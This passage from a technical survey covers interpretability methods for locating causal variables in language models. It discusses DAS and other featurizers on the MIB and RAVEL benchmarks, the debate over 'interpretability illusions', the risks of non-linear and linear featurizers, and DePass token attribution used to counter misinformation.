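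For some pairs, the swap should not change the output. With 28+36 as the counterfactual input, the carry is 1, just as it is for 17+25, so the algorithm still predicts 42. A subspace that has no effect on the output also passes on that pair, so we can't interpret an IIA without knowing what an irrelevant subspace would score.

### Choosing what to swap

A variable rarely corresponds to a few entries of an activation vector, so researchers use a featurizer to re-express the vector in new coordinates. They swap only some of these coordinates between inputs, then convert the result back. MIB compares five featurizers.

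- The full vector involves no featurizer. The tester swaps everything at that position.
- A learned mask keeps the original coordinates and learns which to swap. During training, each coordinate is a blend of its base and counterfactual values, and the blend gradually hardens into a choice of one or the other.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the vector so that the new coordinates follow the directions in which activations vary most.
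- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a sparse combination of many learned directions. The rewriting is imperfect, so MIB adds back the part of the base vector that the SAE fails to reproduce.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions from the test itself.

PCA and SAEs find their coordinates without knowing about the variable, so MIB adds a learned mask to choose among them. DAS needs no such step. It learns $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix $A$, and swaps the vector's values along them:

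$$h' = h_b + A^{\top}A\,(h_c - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the vectors from the base and counterfactual inputs. Training adjusts $A$ to make the model's output after the swap match the algorithm's. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carry.

Suppose the vector has only two entries, with $h_b$ = (3, 1) and $h_c$ = (1, 5), and the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base value along that direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the counterfactual value is 4.6. DAS adds the difference of 2 along the direction, giving (4.2, 2.6). A mask can only replace whole entries, so it can produce (1, 1), (3, 5) or (1, 5). Only (1, 5) has the value 4.6 along the direction, but producing it replaces the whole vector, including the part outside that direction.

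DAS and the masks are trained on the objective that the test measures, though on different pairs, so they should beat swapping the full vector, which involves no training. Comparing DAS with a mask on the original coordinates is more informative, because both are trained this way and differ mainly in whether they can rotate the vector.

### What MIB found

Mueller and colleagues tested the residual stream at every layer, using a few token positions chosen in advance, and kept the best position for each layer. They report the mean over layers, followed by the best layer in brackets. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) repeated the test with random subspaces the same size as those DAS used, which supplies the missing baseline.

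In the multiple-choice tasks, the algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while in the counterfactual input the third is right and is labeled F. If the swapped subspace carries the position, the model should answer C, the label of the third option in the base prompt, but if it carries the letter, the model should answer F.

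The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two middle columns come from the questions about the colours of objects, and the last column comes from prompts about cities. (Published versions of MIB disagree on the carry scores. These are the ones that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code.)

| Method | Carry | Answer position | Answer letter | City's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
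| Random subspace | 26 (26) | 33 (33) | 16 (31) | – |
| Full vector | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) |
| PCA and mask | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) |
| SAE and mask | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) |
| Mask alone | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) |
| DAS | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) |

For the answer letter, the best-layer scores differ little between methods. The full vector reaches 100 because the last token's vector at the last layer determines the next token, so replacing it always reproduces the counterfactual answer. On the easier ARC science questions, the full vector's best-layer score is slightly higher than that of DAS, 100 to 99. But DAS has the higher mean across layers, 88 to 68, because it can isolate the letter at layers where the full vector also carries the position and other information.

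The mean over layers has a different weakness, because it includes layers where even a perfect method should fail. A model can't represent the position of the right answer before it has computed it. The mean is still useful for comparing methods on one variable, but a low mean doesn't show that the variable is missing.

For the answer position and the carry, the random subspaces' scores match what a swap with no effect would get. MIB averages the multiple-choice results over three kinds of counterfactual input, which change the position, the letters or both. When only the letters change, the position stays the same, so the correct output is the base prompt's own answer. A swap with no effect passes on those pairs and fails on the others, which gives 33%. For the carry, half of the pairs are random and about half of those need no change, which gives 25%. For the answer letter, a swap with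 no effect would score about 0, because all three kinds of counterfactual input change the correct letter. The random subspaces score 16 there, probably because the ones for this variable span half of the vector's dimensions and so transfer part of the answer.

Relative to those baselines, the carry results are weak even for DAS. The other half of the pairs always change the carry. For example, when the base input is 17+75 and the counterfactual input is 11+71, the algorithm with the carry swapped predicts 82, which is also the answer to 11+71. A subspace that encoded the counterfactual input's answer, or only its tens digit, would therefore pass the test without encoding the carry. Mueller and colleagues think the tens digit explains the apparent success on these pairs, since DAS failed completely on the random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, which splits numbers into single digits, they consider every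 method to be at chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

DAS has the highest mean in every column, but the SAE features do worse than a mask on the original coordinates. For the answer position, the SAE features score 65 at their best layer, while the full vector scores 68 at its best. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than the original coordinates for this purpose. The tests covered two public collections of SAEs and variables that researchers chose in advance, so SAEs could still be useful for finding variables nobody had thought of.

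For the IOI task, MIB measures error in a predicted logit difference instead of matching outputs. Four attention heads in GPT-2 small carry two signals about the repeated name: which name it is, and whether it came first or second. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula to the effect of reversing each signal:

$$\text{logit difference} = 0.048 + 2.005\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.768\,s_{\text{name}}$$

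Each $s$ is normally 1 and becomes −1 when the swap reverses that signal, so reversing only the name signal should lower the difference from 2.82 to 1.29. DAS had a mean squared error of 2.08 for this variable, compared with 2.82 for the best choice of whole heads. An error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4, nearly as large as the change of 1.5 that the swap should produce. Some of this error probably comes from variation between prompts, which the formula doesn't include.

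### Leaving other attributes unchanged

A subspace that carries a city's continent may also carry its country and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to detect this. In one example, the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" while the tester replaces the subspace's value with its value on "Tokyo is a large city". If the subspace carries the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The tester then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should remain "French", and a change to "Japanese" would show that the subspace also carries the language.

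The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A method's score averages two rates:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is how often the swap changes the chosen attribute to the counterfactual value, and Iso is how often the other attributes keep their original values. Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama2-7B, using either entities or prompt templates that were absent from training. These are some of the scores, each from the method's best layer.

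| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned mask, trained on both rates | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, trained on both rates | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By this formula, a swap with no effect would score about 50, because it would preserve every attribute and change none. The full vector, PCA and the SAE all score lower. But PCA and the SAE were at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues chose features for them with a classifier that predicted the attribute from the activations. The model does not always use the information that a classifier can read. MIB instead selected features with a mask trained on swaps.

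Ordinary DAS trains only on Cause. Swapping the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The version in the last row also trains on Iso, by penalising changes to the other attributes, and it separated continent from time zone much better. It still couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and neither could the other four supervised methods.

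Huang and colleagues treat such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. The failures also make Iso harder to interpret. If a model infers a city's language from its country, successfully changing the country should also change the language. A subspace that encodes the country would then get a lower Iso score for changing the language.

MIB includes a smaller version of RAVEL that covers the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the tester swaps, and the answers to the other half should stay the same. A swap with no effect would therefore score at least 50, so the full vector's mean of 53 for the continent is close to a complete failure.

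### Later methods on the same benchmark

One team entered the variable track of the 2025 competition, submitting two methods that extend DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also uses a small neural network to mix the coordinates during training. Arad and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3.1-8B on MIB's version of RAVEL.

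| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Tanh projection | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Neural network and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The mean rises by 8 to 12 points, and the extra network adds nothing to these gains. On the carry, the tanh projection scored 53 (65), no better than DAS. The team submitted no RAVEL results for Gemma, so we don't know whether the gains hold for another model. Arad and colleagues also call for further checks, since a flexible featurizer might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

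An unsupervised method has since come close to DAS on some of these variables. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide the activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few local directions of variation. For this test, they fit the regions to MIB's training data without using the algorithm, then train a mask to select the centres and directions that carry a variable. MIB selects SAE features with the same kind of mask, but it took its SAEs from public collections, so the regions had the advantage of being fitted to the benchmark's own data.

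| Variable and model | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2-2B | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Country, Gemma-2-2B | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions' leads over DAS on the continent attribute are too small to mean much. Their leads over SAEs are larger, but part of them may come from that advantage. PCA had the same advantage, since MIB computed the principal components from its own data, and the regions still beat it by 7 to 16 points on the RAVEL attributes. This suggests that unsupervised features can do better on these attributes than MIB's first results implied. The answer position is still much easier to find with supervision.

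On Gemma, Shafran and colleagues also tried using only the centres of the regions. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, so for these attributes it was enough to know which region an activation was in. For the answer position, the score fell from 80 to 39, close to the 33 that a swap with no effect would get. The model seems to encode the position as a smaller shift within a region.

### Correct answers and the model's own answers

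DAS needs an algorithm to supply the right output for every swap, so it only works on tasks that someone can reduce to an algorithm. Muratore and Mathis replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule. For the answer position, the list is the prompt's own letters in order, and the rule is that after the swap, the model should give each option in the base prompt the probability it gave the option in the same position on the counterfactual input. If the model gives the second option a probability of 0.8 on the counterfactual input, the training target for the base prompt's second option is also 0.8. Because the target comes from the model, nobody has to supply the correct answer.

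On the science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, Muratore and Mathis's method scored 80 (92) for the position, compared with 74 (84) for DAS. But their method had more training data and more updates, and the two methods performed about equally once they matched the data and number of updates. Their method did worse than DAS on RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers and the targets are less clear.

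The method can be used to study questions that the model gets wrong, which MIB leaves out. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces at one layer of Gemma-2-2B on all the science questions, using either the model's own probabilities or the correct answers as targets. They then tested the subspaces on 589 new pairs. In 111 of these, the model had answered the counterfactual question incorrectly, so the swap should transfer that wrong answer, since it is what the model had computed.

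| Training target | Swaps that transferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 85.9% |
| The model's top answer | 79.3% |
| The correct answer | 72.1% |

The order reversed on the benchmark's own measure, which uses correct answers and excludes the model's mistakes. The subspace trained on correct answers scored 71.5, and the one trained on the model's probabilities scored 70.0. A subspace can therefore score slightly higher on the benchmark while matching the model's own state less well.

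The rule for scoring the output can matter more than the choice of method. MIB lets the model generate freely and checks whether the expected answer appears. Muratore and Mathis also restricted the choice to two sums, one with the carry and one without. At layer 19, the same carry subspace scored 46.3 under the free rule and 71.3 under the restricted one, because the free output was often some third number. Guessing between two sums would score about 50, so 71.3 is less impressive than it looks. It still suggests that the swap can push the model towards the right sum even when the model doesn't produce it.

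Muratore and Mathis also changed the option labels without retraining. If a subspace carries the position itself, swapping its value should work with any labels. When both prompts used lowercase letters, every trained subspace they tried transferred the position perfectly. Swapping a value from a prompt with digit labels into one with the original letters worked 92–96% of the time. Swapping from letters to digits worked only 45–49% of the time, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. With digits, the model must also be using information from outside the subspace, so a high IIA on one prompt format doesn't guarantee that the subspace controls the answer on another.

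## When a subspace swap succeeds for the wrong reason

A swap can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use the swapped subspace. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. It requires two unrelated directions. The activation along the first differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The second direction could affect the output, but the activation along it is the same for both inputs. Swapping along a mixture of the two lets the difference in the first change the activation along the second, which changes the output.

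### A linear example

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$ and three hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | $x$ | 1 |

The output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$, and all of it comes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it stays at 0 for every $x$.

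Suppose we swap the value along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve $h_3$. The base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5.

1. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).
2. Their values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$, a difference of $4/\sqrt2$.
3. Adding this difference along $v$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the base vector, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

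For any pair of inputs, the patched vector is $\big(\tfrac{x+x'}{2}, \tfrac{x'-x}{2}, x\big)$ and the output is $x'$, so the direction would get a perfect IIA. Yet $h_3$ still holds the old value, and swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would have left the output at 1. The patched vector is also off-distribution, since $h_2$ is 0 for every input.

### The illusion in GPT-2

MLP blocks are a likely place to find such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the output of the block's output matrix. The activations can still differ between inputs along those dimensions.

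Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion on the IOI task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, and the original study of the circuit had found no significant contribution from it. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that block's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They then split each direction into a part that later computation ignores and a part that it reads. (No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so there they used only what the name movers read.)

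The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the swap.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
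| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the block's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on the component that the output matrix maps to zero, and swapping every neuron in the block slightly favors the right answer. The residual stream direction behaves as expected of a direction that really carries the signal. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The attention-shifting direction comes from the heads' gradients, so the similarity isn't a result of training on swaps.

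Two further results count against the MLP block. The effect remained when the researchers swapped 100 dimensions instead of one. When they replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the block learned.

In a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, a direction in the MLP activations was trained for each pair of facts, for example so that a swap along it would make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". The swaps often worked, but they stopped working when the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore was removed. Swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

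This helps explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the output matrix of one MLP block, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Peter Hase and others reported in 2023. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is close to an intervention on a single direction. Removing the ignored part of that direction cut the success score from as much as 1 to below 0.001. They don't call the edit itself spurious, because an edit is allowed to change how the model works, but its success doesn't show that the layer stores the fact.

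They expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's input contains the information passed between those components, so some direction in its neuron activations will probably separate the inputs. The block's output matrix can write in almost any direction in the residual stream, so changing the activations along another direction will probably change the model's output.

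Their main recommendation is to search in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it and no signal can bypass the swap. They also recommend checks beyond the final output:

- Remove the part of the direction that later computation ignores, and repeat the swap.
- Measure how much each part varies between inputs. A part that is read but hardly varies is dormant.
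- Swap the whole component and see whether the effect survives.
- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Inputs can make activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can lie partly along them. Removing that part can therefore weaken a faithful direction too.

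Their example is $h_3$, which plainly carries the signal in the toy network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. In their calculation, swapping only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so by that standard $h_3$ would also be an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the line that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1 and gives an output of 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would strengthen the objection, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The reply still has a point, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the suspect direction $v$. With a single output there is only one direction to read, so both candidates reduce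 to it. Without rescaling, $v$ gives 2.6 and does better than $h_3$. Neither version of the check can distinguish the two directions in this network, though the check is more informative in a real MLP block with 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right, which they interpret as finding nothing. They distrust the logit measure because it is a ratio. If a swap lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together flip the answer.

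The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so the experiment can only support the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer". Many directions would pass this test.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations. They traced the signal mainly to layer 8's attention, whose output had an IIA of about 48%. The two groups therefore agree on where the name's position is represented, but disagree about how to describe a direction that produces the effect in a place the model doesn't seem to use.

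The toy network shows why we can't settle this by measuring outputs alone. If we take $v$ as one of the axes, the value along it is $x/\sqrt2$ and its output weight is $\sqrt2$, so $v$ contributes $x$, the entire output. The rest of the hidden vector is $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, which contributes $-x + x = 0$. We can say that $h_3$ carries the signal and the other units contribute nothing, or that $v$ carries it and the rest cancels out. Both descriptions are correct, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge.

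The disagreement is therefore about whether some ways of dividing a model into parts are better than others. Makelov and colleagues think attention heads and MLP blocks are real units, since they tend to do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that every MLP block between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a fact about the network that a good method should find. For attribution to components, the first view seems more useful. If a score credits the layer 8 MLP block with the position signal, a user would expect replacing the block's activations to change the answer, but it doesn't.

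### Non-linear featurizers can fit almost anything

DAS can only rotate activations before swapping them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the featurizer can be any invertible function. They prove that some such function will then give a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
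- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The featurizer works roughly like a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation vector, the featurizer can in principle identify both inputs from the swapped coordinates, then map those coordinates back to an activation vector that produces the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The second assumption holds almost surely for untrained Transformers if we ignore rounding, and the third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

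The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that training will find it, and it doesn't cover models that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues studied both issues experimentally, using reversible neural networks as featurizers.

One experiment on indirect object identification (IOI) tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the featurizers could still align them with the algorithm. With randomly initialised models of every size, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%.

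The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A featurizer with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Featurizers with one or two layers reached nearly perfect IIA only later in training, and the IIA of a linear map followed the model's accuracy fairly closely. A researcher who used only the eight-layer featurizer would have concluded that the model implemented the algorithm before it was trained.

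A smaller experiment shows that flexible featurizers can hide differences between layers. A three-layer network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the variables for whether each pair is equal became much harder to find in the third layer, which suggests that the network had already combined them. With non-linear maps, every layer scored close to the maximum. The most complex map also scored above 80% on an untrained version of the network.

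Training didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that simply stores the first vector, the IIA stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues blame on a lack of capacity. The perfect IOI scores also depended on names seen in training, and the IIA was low when the test sentences used new ones. The featurizers had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read and change the order.

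A high score from a non-linear featurizer is therefore weak evidence unless the same featurizer scores poorly on a model that can't have the variable. This applies to the shared-task methods that beat DAS on city attributes. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that those gains are spurious. Passing rotated coordinates through tanh changes DAS far less than adding an eight-layer network would, and it didn't beat DAS on the carry, where unlimited flexibility should have helped. The version with an extra network scored 81 for the answer position in Llama-3.1-8B, against 77 for DAS, on a task with only about 100 training examples. Running both versions on an untrained Llama would be a natural comparison.

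### Linear maps are not always safe

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear featurizers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Harding and Icard, gives this some support by noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables, and the lack of examples in language models may be partly because most searches have used linear maps.

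*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a separate problem with linear maps. A "parasite feature" links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike in the argument about MLP blocks, the model may use both directions, but not together.

The risk depends on what the map can do. A swap of one coordinate under an invertible linear map has the form

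$$h' = h_b + w\,\big[r\cdot(h_c - h_b)\big], \qquad r\cdot w = 1$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the base and counterfactual vectors, $r$ is the direction the swap reads and $w$ is the direction it writes. In DAS, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector of length 1, which limits how hard the swap can push.

Suppose one coordinate is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and another makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −3 for both. We want to use the subject's gender to make the verb plural, although no competent model of English uses gender this way. When DAS swaps from "the woman" into "the man", it can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, so the verb stays singular. A linear map can instead read along (1, 0) and write along (1, 3). The subjects differ by 2 in the first coordinate, so the map adds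 (2, 6) to the base vector (−1, −3). The result is (1, 3), which makes the verb plural.

*Parasite Features* proves that such a linear map exists whenever the separating and steering directions exist and the inputs in each group are close enough together. It also proves a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. In the experiments, the researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number.

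It was also enough to give strong results for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where DAS had done poorly. Two checks suggest that these results did not come from finding a variable that DAS had missed.

For the first check, the researchers moved prompts to points throughout the two-coordinate space and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry were clearly separated, but both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved the prompts in a different direction. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

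For the second check, they removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 ± 0.13%. The model hardly depended on the coordinates, although other parts could have compensated for their loss. The researchers also used the same difference between prompts to change answers by amounts other than 10, which would not be expected of a real carry. These results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a non-linear form.

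### Choosing controls

Each of these failures needs a different control. Held-out inputs expose a featurizer that has memorised names, as in the IOI experiment with Pythia, but not a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still reduced the logit difference by 46.7%.

An untrained copy of the model is a better control for flexible featurizers. The tester trains the same featurizer on it, with the same data and settings, and compares the two scores. On IOI, the non-linear featurizers would have scored no higher on the trained model than on the untrained one. This control is less useful against parasite features, because a trained model has directions that separate inputs and steer outputs in meaningful ways, and an untrained one may not.

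Limits on complexity help too, but nobody has a principled way to set them. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations. A complex probe can learn the task itself, while a simple one can miss information that is there. One remedy, since adapted to swap tests, was to measure how well the probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Another was to report accuracy at several levels of complexity, but neither settled the debate. Even the linear maps on IOI sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

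Testers can also check whether the patched activations resemble normal ones. This check would reveal the problem in the toy network, because $h_2$ is never 2 on a real input. But it can miss a parasite feature, since a swap that makes a verb plural may produce activations much like those of an ordinary plural sentence. Testers therefore still need the checks inside the model when a swap passes every test on its output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same distinction formally: a model and an algorithm can agree under every matched intervention without that agreement determining where the model represents each variable.

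## Tracing tokens and outputs through a chosen direction

Swapping the activation along a direction can show that the direction affects the output, but not which words in the prompt made that activation high or low. Someone who has found a direction that signals a false statement may want to know which words triggered it. Attribution can trace the activation back to those words, or trace forward from the direction to find what it added to the output.

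DePass can do both because it carries additive parts of each vector through the layers. If $v$ is the direction and the vector at position $i$ has one part per input token, then

$$v\cdot X_i = \sum_{m} v\cdot X_{\text{dec}}[i,m]$$

and each term is token $m$'s score for the direction at that position. The scores always add up to the activation along $v$, which is no more a guarantee of faithfulness here than it was for the output.

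### Finding the words behind an "untruthful" direction

Hong and colleagues tested these scores by using them to counteract misinformation. They put a false sentence before a question, found the tokens that contributed most to an "untruthful" direction, and removed those tokens. The questions came from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For TruthfulQA, the model chose between one right and one wrong option.

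The direction came from linear probes. For each layer, the researchers trained a classifier to tell truthful prompts from untruthful ones using the final token's vector. Accuracy often exceeded 90% in the middle and later layers. They then applied the probes from layer 10 onward to every token and flagged tokens whose average probability of being untruthful was above 0.5. Finally, they compared two ways of choosing which tokens to remove.

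- TACS, an earlier method, removes the flagged tokens themselves.
- DePass traces the flagged tokens' vectors back to the input and removes the tokens that contributed most to the untruthful direction. It removes as many tokens as TACS does.

The two methods can pick different words because information moves forward through a prompt. One example describes an artist who lives in "Berlin, the capital of France". Nothing is false until "France", so a probe can't detect the falsehood any earlier. DePass can attribute the falsehood to earlier words, and it scored "capital" −8.25 and "Berlin" −2.02, where negative scores support the untruthful label.

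These are the accuracies on CounterFact, in per cent.

| Model | Question only | With false sentence | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 60.68 | 4.88 | 13.06 | 34.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.20 | 9.51 | 33.29 | 55.62 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 |
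| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |

DePass beat TACS on all six models, and on two of them it restored accuracy almost to what it was without the false sentence. The results on TruthfulQA were less clear.

| Model | Question only | With false sentence | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 73.56 | 38.92 | 49.33 | 53.00 |
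| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 89.96 | 65.61 | 74.54 | 76.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

DePass did 2 to 5 points better than TACS on the Llama models, but TACS did better on both Qwen2 models. After either kind of masking, Llama-2-7b still scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

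Better accuracy is only indirect evidence that the scores are faithful. The scores are meant to identify the tokens that pushed the activation towards "untruthful". A direct test would remove those tokens and measure the activation, but Hong and colleagues measured whether the answers improved, which can happen for other reasons. Suppose the false sentence is "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is French", when the right answer is Korean. Deleting either "French" or the name removes the misinformation, so a rule that always deleted the last word of the sentence might improve accuracy without using any information about the model.

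The paper reports no control that removes random tokens from the false sentence, so we don't know how much of Llama-2-7b's 33-point gain depended on the scores. TACS is a partial control because it removes the same number of tokens. But it may be easy to beat on CounterFact, since it can flag words that merely come after the falsehood.

The model might also not use the probe's direction. It could copy "French" from the false sentence by another route, in which case removing the word would help even if the direction didn't matter. The test therefore depends on the probe, the scores and the method of removing tokens, so TACS's wins on the Qwen2 models could come from any of the three.

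### Separating language from meaning

To trace a subspace forward, Hong and colleagues split each vector at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into two parts:

$$h = Ph + (I-P)h$$

Here $P$ projects the vector onto the directions that a classifier used to identify a prompt's language. They called this part the language subspace and everything else the semantic subspace. They carried the two parts through the remaining layers separately, then used the unembedding matrix to see which words each part promoted.

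One prompt asked for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. The semantic part promoted "Dutch" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language part promoted "a" and "the" for the English prompt, "de" and "né" for the French one, and "nicht" and "die" for the German one. The language parts also grouped by language in a cluster plot.

The plot is weak evidence because the researchers built the subspace from a language classifier's weights. The parts were bound to differ by language at layer 15, and the plot shows only that the difference persisted to the last layer. The decoded words come from a few prompts, and the published example for Qwen2-7B separates meaning from language less cleanly. For a question about where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died, the semantic part promoted "Minneapolis" in French, German and Spanish. In English, its top words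 included "order" and "which" but no city. In English and German, the language part promoted "San", which looks like the start of a city's name.

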